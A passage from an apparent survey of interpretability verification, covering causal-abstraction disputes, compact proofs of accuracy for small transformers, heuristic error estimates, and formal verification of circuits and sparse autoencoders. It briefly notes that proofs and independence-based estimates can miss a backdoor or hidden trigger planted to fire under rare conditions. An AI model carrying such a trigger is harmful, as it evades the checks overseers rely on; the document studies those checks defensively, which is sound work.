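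Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4% of swaps, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job, so a partial effect from one of them is still significant. The two groups agree on the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, the IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about whether a swap that works through an unusual route is an error or a discovery about the network, and it is an error if we want to know which route the network takes on ordinary inputs.

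### Choosing between accounts

Limiting the alignment map to rotations blocks the construction behind the theorem. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. This contrast makes the linear result look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Using only rotations also means assuming that networks store variables linearly, and they cite strong evidence of exceptions.

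Testing the map on new inputs is a second safeguard. When the Pythia researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map had low IIA on the test set, so it had learned something specific to the training names. Wu and colleagues similarly criticized another experiment by Makelov and colleagues for training a direction on a single pair of facts without testing it on others. But testing on new inputs doesn't catch every false match. The misleading direction in GPT-2 still had its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. XOR has only four inputs, which leaves hardly any to hold out for testing.

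Controls are useful because they measure how easily a method finds a match. The flexible map also finds a match in untrained networks, so it fails a control that Lu and colleagues' search passed. To check for a misleading direction, a better control is to replace the whole component, since an effect that appears only when we swap part of it needs further explanation.

If two accounts still pass, we could prefer the simpler one. *Evaluating Explanations* compares explanations by their virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. It draws on four accounts from the philosophy of science and finds that interpretability researchers neglect some virtues, including simplicity. But simplicity depends on the language we use. With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations, P needs four operations and Q needs five. If we also allow the gate "x and not y", which Méloux and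 colleagues include in their labellings, both need three. Preferring P would also give the wrong answer for the network with g₁ and g₂, which computes Q's values. At most, we can use simplicity to choose between accounts that the experiments haven't ruled out.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that size is a reliable way to choose between explanations, because they see no good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one more node. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an account to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations, as physics does with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

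Whether it is acceptable for different accounts to pass the same tests depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to change a model's answers may need only a direction that reliably changes them, but an engineer who wants to predict the effect of removing a neuron needs to know which neuron holds "a or b". Two placements of "a or b" can pass the same swap tests and still give different predictions.

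### What a specification written in advance changes

A researcher who writes down P before looking at the network tests one algorithm instead of 56. This keeps them from choosing a formula because it happens to pass, and it fixes in advance which results would count against the hypothesis. If P passes, that is evidence that the network's activations can play the roles of P's variables. But other formulas might also have passed, and P might have more than one possible location in the network.

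Naming the algorithm in advance does not solve the problem of an unrestricted map, because the theorem applies to every algorithm for the task. Before testing, the researcher also has to fix the kind of map, the number of directions and the places to search, as Lu and colleagues largely did for binary increment.

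## Can knowing the mechanism shorten a proof about behaviour?

Explanations of trained networks are rarely as exact as that of the n-input neuron, so a proof that relies on one must also limit how much the unexplained part of the network can worsen its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Its proofs take millions of times fewer operations than running the network on every input, but they guarantee a lower accuracy than the networks achieve.

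### The form of the theorem

Each theorem has the form "average score ≥ b". The score can be anything that a behavioural specification lets us compute for a single input. Here the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so the average score is the network's accuracy.

The proof has two parts. One is a computation C, which takes the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's accuracy. Running C on a particular network gives b, and a record of that run completes the proof. The record is far longer than the argument, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

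An explanation of the network helps a researcher design C, but the argument does not assume that the explanation is true. If someone runs C on a network that works differently, the bound will probably be low but still correct. Scores from sampled axioms come with no such guarantee for inputs outside the sample.

C could return 0 without reading the weights, which gives a vacuous bound. It could also run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but soon requires an infeasible amount of computation. Between these extremes, shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds.

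For whatever it leaves unexplained, C considers the possible value that would do the most damage to the network's answer. If the network would still answer correctly with that value, it also answers correctly with the real one. In an ordinary patching experiment, a researcher might instead replace an unexplained activation with its average and see what happens.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

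The main example is a network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and it represents each position as a list of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The copies' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

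In such a small network, the score for each possible answer is the sum of two contributions. One comes directly from the last number in the list, and the other is a weighted average of what the attention head reads from all four. The researchers multiplied out the weight matrices to get tables of these effects, and found a simple mechanism:

- Attention favours larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The last number, which supplies the query, makes little difference to this.
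- The head copies what it attends to. For numbers above about 6, attending to a number raises the score of that same number more than any other.
- Position and the direct contribution hardly matter. Deleting the effect of position on attention left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

For the input 20, 50, 47, 31, the number 50 receives about 98% of the attention. If we change the 47 to 49, the share going to 50 falls to about 77%. Inputs whose two largest numbers are close together are therefore the hard cases for a proof.

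### Removing cases from the proof

The first shortcut needs only the network's architecture and the fact that position hardly matters. Suppose the largest number is m, the last number is q, and w is some wrong answer. Let a(x) be the attention score of a number x, and let d(x) be the lead that w would have over m if the head attended only to x, including the direct contribution of q. Ignoring position, the network prefers m to w exactly when

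e^a(x₁) d(x₁) + e^a(x₂) d(x₂) + e^a(x₃) d(x₃) + e^a(x₄) d(x₄) < 0.

Each number has its own term in this sum, so replacing all the numbers other than m and q with whichever of those others has the largest term cannot lower the sum. If the network still prefers m after the replacement, it also preferred m before. For the input 10, 40, 25, 12, it is enough to check 10, 40, 10, 12 and 25, 40, 25, 12.

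C now considers only the largest number, the last number, one other number and how many times that other number occurs. There are about 87,000 ways to choose the three numbers. C also assumes the worst order, and it computes the tables of effects once, so each case takes only a few operations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% and takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. It doesn't use the fact that attention favours larger numbers or that the head copies.

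To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, C has to use the preference for larger numbers. In one of the networks, attending to the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. Another number could typically favour some wrong answer by about 43 if it got all the attention. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces that figure to about 13, still more than the lead. For a number three below the largest, the figure is only about 1.1.

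If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, it therefore doesn't matter which numbers they are. C sets a required gap, usually between 1 and 5, and assumes the worst contribution from any number further below the largest than that. It counts an input as wrong if another number lies within the gap, although the network usually gets such inputs right. In the network the researchers studied most closely, about 6.9% of inputs are counted as wrong for this reason. Finding good gaps takes a lot of computation but doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

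Taking the worst case separately for each part of the network can combine cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part contributes +10 when the last number is 5 and −10 when it is 6, and another part contributes −10 and +10 in the same two cases. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minima gives −20. C can avoid this by moving the average effect of the last number from one part into the other before taking the minima. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

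### What each proof costs

Another family of proofs uses the attention table's very simple structure. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a table as a sum of simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row, ordered from largest to smallest. For the attention table, the first component is about 620 times as large as the second, so C can compute the first exactly and bound the rest. It can do the same for the table of direct contributions.

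| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention table, crude limit on the rest | 0.284 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct table | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
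| Simplified direct table, crude limit on the rest | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The crude limits use only the SVD, while the better ones use how much each row of a matrix varies. The last bound in the table corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof probably certifies only inputs that repeat one number four times, of which there are 64, since attention can't favour the wrong number there. At this size, the simplified tables need no fewer operations than the plain sub-cubic proof, but the number of operations needed to handle them grows more slowly with the vocabulary.

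The benefit of short proofs is clearer for longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 94.1% for lists of five numbers and 91.4% for lists of ten.

A random sample would give a tighter estimate of average accuracy, and Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the true accuracy on the longer lists. A proof adds certainty and also covers individual inputs. C's figure of 95.3% comes from counting the inputs on which it proves the answer right, so the guarantee holds for each of them, however often they occur in use. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 4.7%, which could include a hidden trigger like the one in the code-writing model without making the theorem false.

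The theorems also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round results. The researchers expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they leave this to future work.

### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives what Gross and colleagues call the unexplained dimensionality, which is how many numbers a proof still has to look up because the explanation doesn't determine them. Checking every input treats the network as a list of 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ unexplained numbers. The cubic proof needs only five tables of effects, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4. Together they have 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

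Of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. This is partly unavoidable, since a proof needs at least one step for each number it leaves unexplained. The count of unexplained dimensions also depends on how the researcher divides the network into explained and unexplained parts.

Proofs that used more of the explanation also tended to give worse bounds, because each added simplification discards something real about the network. A fairer test of the explanation is to keep the kind of proof fixed and vary the network. Among proofs that simplify the attention table to one component, bounds were tighter for networks whose tables were closer to having only one component. For one such method, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

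The second half of the explanation, that the head copies what it attends to, has so far done little to shorten the proofs. The network copies 64 different numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions. The researchers don't understand this process well enough to check it without a lot of computation, so C still has to multiply out the whole copying table.

### Why small errors grow

Short proofs fail mainly because small errors add up in the worst case, even if they mostly cancel in the real network. The attention table is the product of four weight matrices. Without their main components, these matrices look like random noise. In one network, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85, which is harmless because raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

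To find the figure of 1.85, however, C has to multiply the matrices, which is the work that a shorter proof tries to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger limits:

| How C limits the effect of the noise | Limit | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two, then combine the limits for those | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Combine the largest singular values of all four | 43 | 6 |
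| Combine limits from the sizes of the entries, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of all four | 2,732 | 391 |

With the last method, the noise could outweigh a difference of 391 between two numbers. The numbers only go up to 63, so C could no longer show that attention favours the larger one.

The third row shows how the overestimates arise. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any input. Multiplying the four values gives the right answer only if the input that each matrix stretches most comes out in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Random matrices rarely line up like this, but C can't rule it out without checking whether these directions align. If C overestimated the error by a factor of two at each of 20 steps, the final limit would be about a million times too high.

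Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, better explanations alone won't solve the problem, because part of the network's reliability has no explanation shorter than the computation itself.

### Judging rival accounts of a network

Proof length and the tightness of the bound can also help to choose between explanations that pass the same experiments. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used both to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, reads two permutations, x and y, and outputs their combination, xy.

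Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, so that multiplying matrices combines permutations. They didn't explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron tests a condition such as "the combination sends object 1 to place 3". When the condition is false, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of all permutations that don't meet it.

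Wu and colleagues found a more specific structure. As in the first account, a matrix ρ(x) stands for each permutation x. But the network also has a small set B of vectors that these matrices only rearrange. In a typical case, B consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. There is a neuron for each ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors from B, and together these neurons give a possible answer z the score

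−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where a is a fixed vector and the sum runs over all the pairs. Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only rearrange B, we can relabel the vectors without changing the sum. The expression inside the ReLU then becomes a · (b − b′), and b · ρ(z)b′ becomes b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′, where x⁻¹ undoes x.

This shows why the network tends to choose the right answer. If z = xy, then x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, so the score depends on the products b · b′. These are largest when b and b′ are the same vector. Large products would lower the score because of the minus sign, but the ReLU is zero for those pairs.

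The relabelled sum also shortens the proof. It depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer has the same lead over its competitors for every pair of inputs. Running an idealised network once is therefore enough to find its lead on all 14,400 pairs. The verifier program then works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed account exactly.
2. Find a lower limit on the right answer's lead in that network.
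3. Use the real weights to find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is greater than the possible reduction.

For example, if the ideal lead is 5 and the real scores can reduce it by at most 4, the real network must be right. Any guarantee produced this way holds even if the account of the mechanism is wrong, because step 3 measures the difference from the real weights.

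Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Checking every input took an average of 2.2 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The verifier based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers also built a verifier from Stander and colleagues' account, and its accuracy bound was 0% for every network.

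They found a reason for many of the networks where the new account failed. In some, the vector a was not the same for every pair, and in others, some pairs had no neuron. Either departure breaks the relabelling argument, but the networks still gave the right answers, so there is at least one other mechanism to explain.

The bound of 0% is weaker evidence against Stander and colleagues' account than it seems. To get it, Wu and colleagues had to turn that informal account into a verifier, and they acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in doing so. They also show that a neuron's input weights fit their new account if and only if the weights have both of the properties that the two earlier groups had observed. Both groups had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had described precisely how the neurons work together.

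Apart from its use in the proofs, the new account explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional matrix representations much more often than the other. The smallest set B has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

By contrast, causal experiments did not separate the accounts. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account cannot hold, the results still seemed to support it. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations because they take many explanatory virtues into account, including accuracy, measured by the bound, and simplicity, measured by the length of the proof. Louis Jaburi co-wrote both that paper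 and the one by Wu and colleagues, so the recommendation is not independent.

### An MLP that computes an integral

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP, but MLPs do much of the computation in ordinary transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59. The training setup fixes the attention so that each of the four heads always gives the two inputs equal weight. Earlier researchers had run the network on every input and found that the MLP doubles a frequency, turning cos(k(a + b)/2) into cos(k(a + b)), but hadn't explained how.

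Yip and colleagues found that, for each of a few frequencies k, neuron i contributes approximately

wᵢ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the score of a possible answer c. This leaves out a factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency. The angles φᵢ are spread fairly evenly around a circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron as a thin rectangle. Its width is wᵢ and its height is the rest of the expression. The exact area is (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

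We can bound the MLP's error without running it on any inputs. The researchers split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute value has a slope of at most 2, so it differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding these bounds over all neurons, plus an allowance because the second angle in the formula is not exactly 2φᵢ, gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c.

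For the network's four frequencies, the proved limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the correct value. The actual errors were only 3–5%. A naive method gives a limit of 85%, so 70% is a modest improvement, though Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100% as useful. Results were somewhat better across the 151 networks they trained. Where the actual errors were below 10%, the median proved limit was 40%.

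The proved error differs from the actual error for the same kind of reason as in the attention table. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse in the next, but the researchers know of no quick way to prove how much.

Their theorem bounds the error in the MLP's output but doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. At any single frequency, the closest wrong answer's score is within 0.6% of the right answer's, so an error bound of 48% is far too loose to separate them. Combining several frequencies separates the answers better, but the researchers don't derive an accuracy guarantee from this.

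Their analysis also explained a discrepancy in earlier work. The factor left out above, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, is close to zero for some input pairs, which should make the right answer hard to distinguish. Yet a formula without this factor fits the network's scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons have a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, that supports the right answer when the factor is small.

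### Presuming that errors are independent

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with errors that build up by estimating what typically happens instead of setting worst-case limits. They point to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs. Christiano and his colleagues propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revising the estimate. They call this a heuristic argument.

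Suppose a network makes 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically around 0.1. If we learn that two of them always have the same sign, the estimate rises to 0.101. If we learn that all of them always have the same sign, the estimate rises to 1.

The noise in the attention table gives a rough test of this approach. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values from the same distribution and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference that the noise made to the attention scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 1.85 for the real matrices. Presuming independence therefore gave an estimate that was about 30% too low, but much closer than the limits from the less compute-intensive worst-case methods in the table, which ranged from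 7.94 to 2,732.

The researchers noticed that the errors were larger for larger numbers, so the noise evidently had some structure. They suggest that training leaves these errors in place because, when the largest number is high, the second largest tends to be further below it, so a small error in attention does less harm. Because training adjusts all the weights together to suit the task, it can create connections between errors that look random when we examine each matrix separately.

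A heuristic estimate of this kind does not guarantee that the average score is at least b. Unlike a proved bound, which remains true whatever anyone later discovers about the network, it can change whenever someone finds another connection, and it cannot show that none remain. It also lacks the confidence level that a random sample provides. However, because it uses the weights instead of test results, it might assign a probability to failures too rare to appear in any sample. But if someone has trained a network to misbehave under a rare condition, many small effects may combine only when that condition holds, and an estimate that assumes they are unrelated could miss the danger.

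## Can a verifier guarantee that a circuit or a replacement network matches the model?

The proofs in the previous section relied on computations that researchers had designed by hand for one kind of network. Verifiers work on any network they can read, and researchers have recently started using them to check whether a simplified version of a network agrees with the original. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for circuits, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does it for replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, from which researchers read features.

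### The verification query

A verification query pairs a condition on a network's input with a forbidden condition on its output. A counterexample is an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. The verifier finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time without an answer.

A small network from one of Hadad and colleagues' proofs shows how this works. It has three internal units, v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x, and outputs v₁ − v₂ + v₃. The first two units cancel, so the output is always x. We ask whether the output can exceed 1.2 when x lies between −1 and 1.

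Most verifiers start with bound propagation, which carries limits on the possible values through the network one layer at a time. They differ in how tight those limits are:

- The simplest method keeps a separate range for each unit. Here v₁ and v₂ lie between 0 and 1 and v₃ lies between −1 and 1, so the output is at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This limit is too high because it lets v₁ be 1 while v₂ is 0, although the two are always equal.
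- Linear bound propagation limits each unit by straight lines in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5x and at most 0.5x + 0.5. The output is therefore at most (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x + x, which is x + 0.5 and never more than 1.5.
- Branch and bound splits the region and treats each part separately. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x and the output is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the output is at most 0. This settles the query, because the output never exceeds 1.

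All three methods are sound, meaning they never verify a false statement. Only the third is complete, meaning it settles every query given enough time. Complete verification is possible for ReLU networks with linear conditions, but the problem is NP-hard, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of units. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

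### Joining a circuit to its network

To compare a circuit with the full network, Hadad and colleagues place the two side by side and give them the same input. The joined network outputs both sets of scores, so a query can forbid any input for which they differ by more than a tolerance δ. Let f_G be the full network, and let f_C be the network with every component outside the circuit C set to a constant, which is zero in the experiments. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

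|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

In the small network, the circuit that contains only v₁ computes f_C(x) = ReLU(x). It matches the network exactly at x = 0.05. But if Z contains every input within 0.2 of that point and δ is 0.1, then x = −0.15 is a counterexample, because the network outputs −0.15 and the circuit outputs 0.

A second definition runs the circuit on a fixed input x and gives all the other components the values they take on another input z, instead of the constant zero. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of f_G(x) for every z in the region. The verifier again works on a joined network, in which one branch processes z and supplies values to the other. In the small network, the circuit with only v₃ passes this test because v₁ and v₂ cancel for every z.

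This second test is weak when the region is small, because the patched values come from inputs close to x and are therefore close to the values the components would have had anyway. If the region contains only x, every circuit passes, including an empty one.

### What the certified circuits cover

Hadad and colleagues tested both definitions on four small vision networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates control values for an aircraft on a runway. For each circuit, they chose three test images that the network handles well, all from the same class in the classification tasks. Starting with the full network, they went through the components once and dropped each one if the remaining circuit still passed. In the sampled version, the circuit had to pass only on the three images. In the certified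 version, the verifier had to prove that the circuit was input-robust in a small box around each image. They then used the verifier to check the sampled circuits over the same boxes.

| Network | Components | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the boxes | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
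| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took less than a second on every network. All the certified circuits hold over the boxes because the method removes a component only when the verifier has a proof. The informative results are the low percentages for the sampled circuits and the small number of extra components in the certified ones. The percentages exclude the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

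However, three images are a very small sample. The sampled search also keeps removing components as long as the circuit stays within the tolerance, so it tends to stop close to the limit, where a slight change to an image can push the difference over it. Hadad and colleagues compare only sampled and certified searches, but a search that also tested some deliberately altered images might find more robust circuits with much less computation than certification.

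The main results also use a permissive output condition. For the three classifiers, the query bounds only the score of the correct class, to within 2.0 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for GTSRB. A circuit could satisfy this condition and still choose the wrong class if another class's score rose far enough. The certified MNIST circuits averaged 12.0 of the network's 34 neurons when the researchers required the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 when they required all ten scores to stay within 4.0.

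The size of the box has a similar effect. At the radius in the table, 0.01, a certified MNIST circuit has about 16 neurons. At 0.05 it has about 29, so certification removes almost no neurons, and none of the sampled circuits hold. Each certificate also applies only near its own three images of a seven, so the experiment doesn't show that one circuit recognises sevens in general.

In the patching experiments, circuits found by zeroing the other components held in 58.0% of MNIST cases and 46.4% of CIFAR-10 cases. Certifying a circuit took about 12 minutes for MNIST and 90 minutes for CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters because the tolerance was much stricter, at 0.1. The excluded cases are a more serious problem here, since the verifier ran out of time on 31% of the CIFAR-10 checks.

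### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output is the exclusive "or" of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if the exclusive "or" of its nodes is x₂ for all inputs.

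| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some node breaks the circuit | all six nodes | v₁ is essential, but v₆ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | no node can go alone, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither node is enough alone |
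| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | it equals x₂ |

Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit. It is also locally minimal by their definition, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

Sixteen of the 64 possible circuits in this network are faithful, and five of those are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and any pair that combines v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. So proving that a circuit has no superfluous parts doesn't prove that it is the only such circuit. Méloux and colleagues found this problem in trained networks.

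Stronger kinds of minimality take more queries, and each query can last up to 45 seconds. For the 34 neurons of the MNIST network, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes up to 595 queries, because the search goes through the neurons repeatedly until no single neuron can be removed.

A single pass of 34 queries is enough for subset-minimality if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component of C that is not in C′. When the search considered removing c, everything in C′ was still present, so by monotonicity the circuit without c would have passed the test and the search would have removed c.

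The toy network's test is not monotone, since v₁ alone passes but v₁ with v₂ fails. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone if it requires both input-robustness and patching-robustness and meets two conditions. First, the patching region must contain the input region. Second, taking some components' activations from one input in the patching region and the rest from another must give a combination that some single input in that region produces. Under these conditions, adding a component to the circuit only replaces a patched value with one that the test already covered.

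The second condition is very strong. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so pairing the first layer's activations from one image with the second layer's from another gives a combination that no image produces, unless the second layer is constant throughout the region. The MNIST network has two hidden layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The test may still be monotone on that network, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

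Their method for finding the smallest circuit also assumes that the test is monotone. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. Under the assumption, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest collection that does so, called a minimum hitting set, is the smallest faithful circuit. For example, if the blocking sets are {A} and {B, C}, the smallest circuits are {A, B} and {A, C}. If we know only some of the blocking sets, the size of their minimum hitting set is still a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

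Without monotonicity, the method can return a circuit much larger than necessary. In the six-node network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the output, so each is a blocking set by itself, and the smallest hitting set contains all five. That set passes the faithfulness test, so the algorithm would return it as the smallest circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 MNIST images, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. This can take more than 6,500 queries per image, so they ran the queries in parallel. Every circuit from the greedy search was at least as large as the lower limit from the hitting set, and some matched it. In one case the method returned an empty circuit, because the test passed with every neuron patched. They left this case out of the results, but it shows that patching from a small region can make components look unnecessary.

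### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition gives a rough idea of the field's progress. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 benchmarks with a total of 3,618 queries (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first that year. The runner-up was a tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months, mainly by having the language model Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

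The largest network among the benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2's 124 million. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000. A network can be included in the competition even if no tool solved its queries, and parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the image-generating networks have tens of millions of parameters but only five input numbers that can vary, which makes it easier to split the input region into parts. Language models have long inputs and attention layers that multiply activations together, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges.

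The organisers also had to decide when a counterexample counts. Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but the networks run with rounding, so an input that barely violates a specification in one program can satisfy it in another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts if the rounded output misses the forbidden region by at most 0.0001, but such a counterexample can't overrule another tool's proof. A certificate that a circuit stays within δ of its network has the same weakness when the difference is very close to δ.

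The 2026 version of the competition's specification language is the first that can express a property involving several networks. Researchers may therefore no longer need to join a circuit and its model into one network by hand to compare them.

### Features that change with a synonym

Ladner and Althoff avoid the problem of scale by verifying one layer at a time. They study two kinds of replacement network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder takes the input h of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

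TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h).

As in a sparse autoencoder, W_enc produces a long list of features, φ sets most of them to zero, and W_dec turns the rest back into activations. The model never computes these features, so they describe it only to the extent that the replacement behaves like the part it replaces.

The researchers first asked whether the active features stay the same when a sentence keeps its meaning. They chose an ambiguous word in each sentence and changed the words before it in three ways: one synonym (minor), synonyms for every content word (medium), or a complete rephrasing by a language model (major). They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are the averages over all layers:

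| Model | Autoencoder, minor | Autoencoder, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
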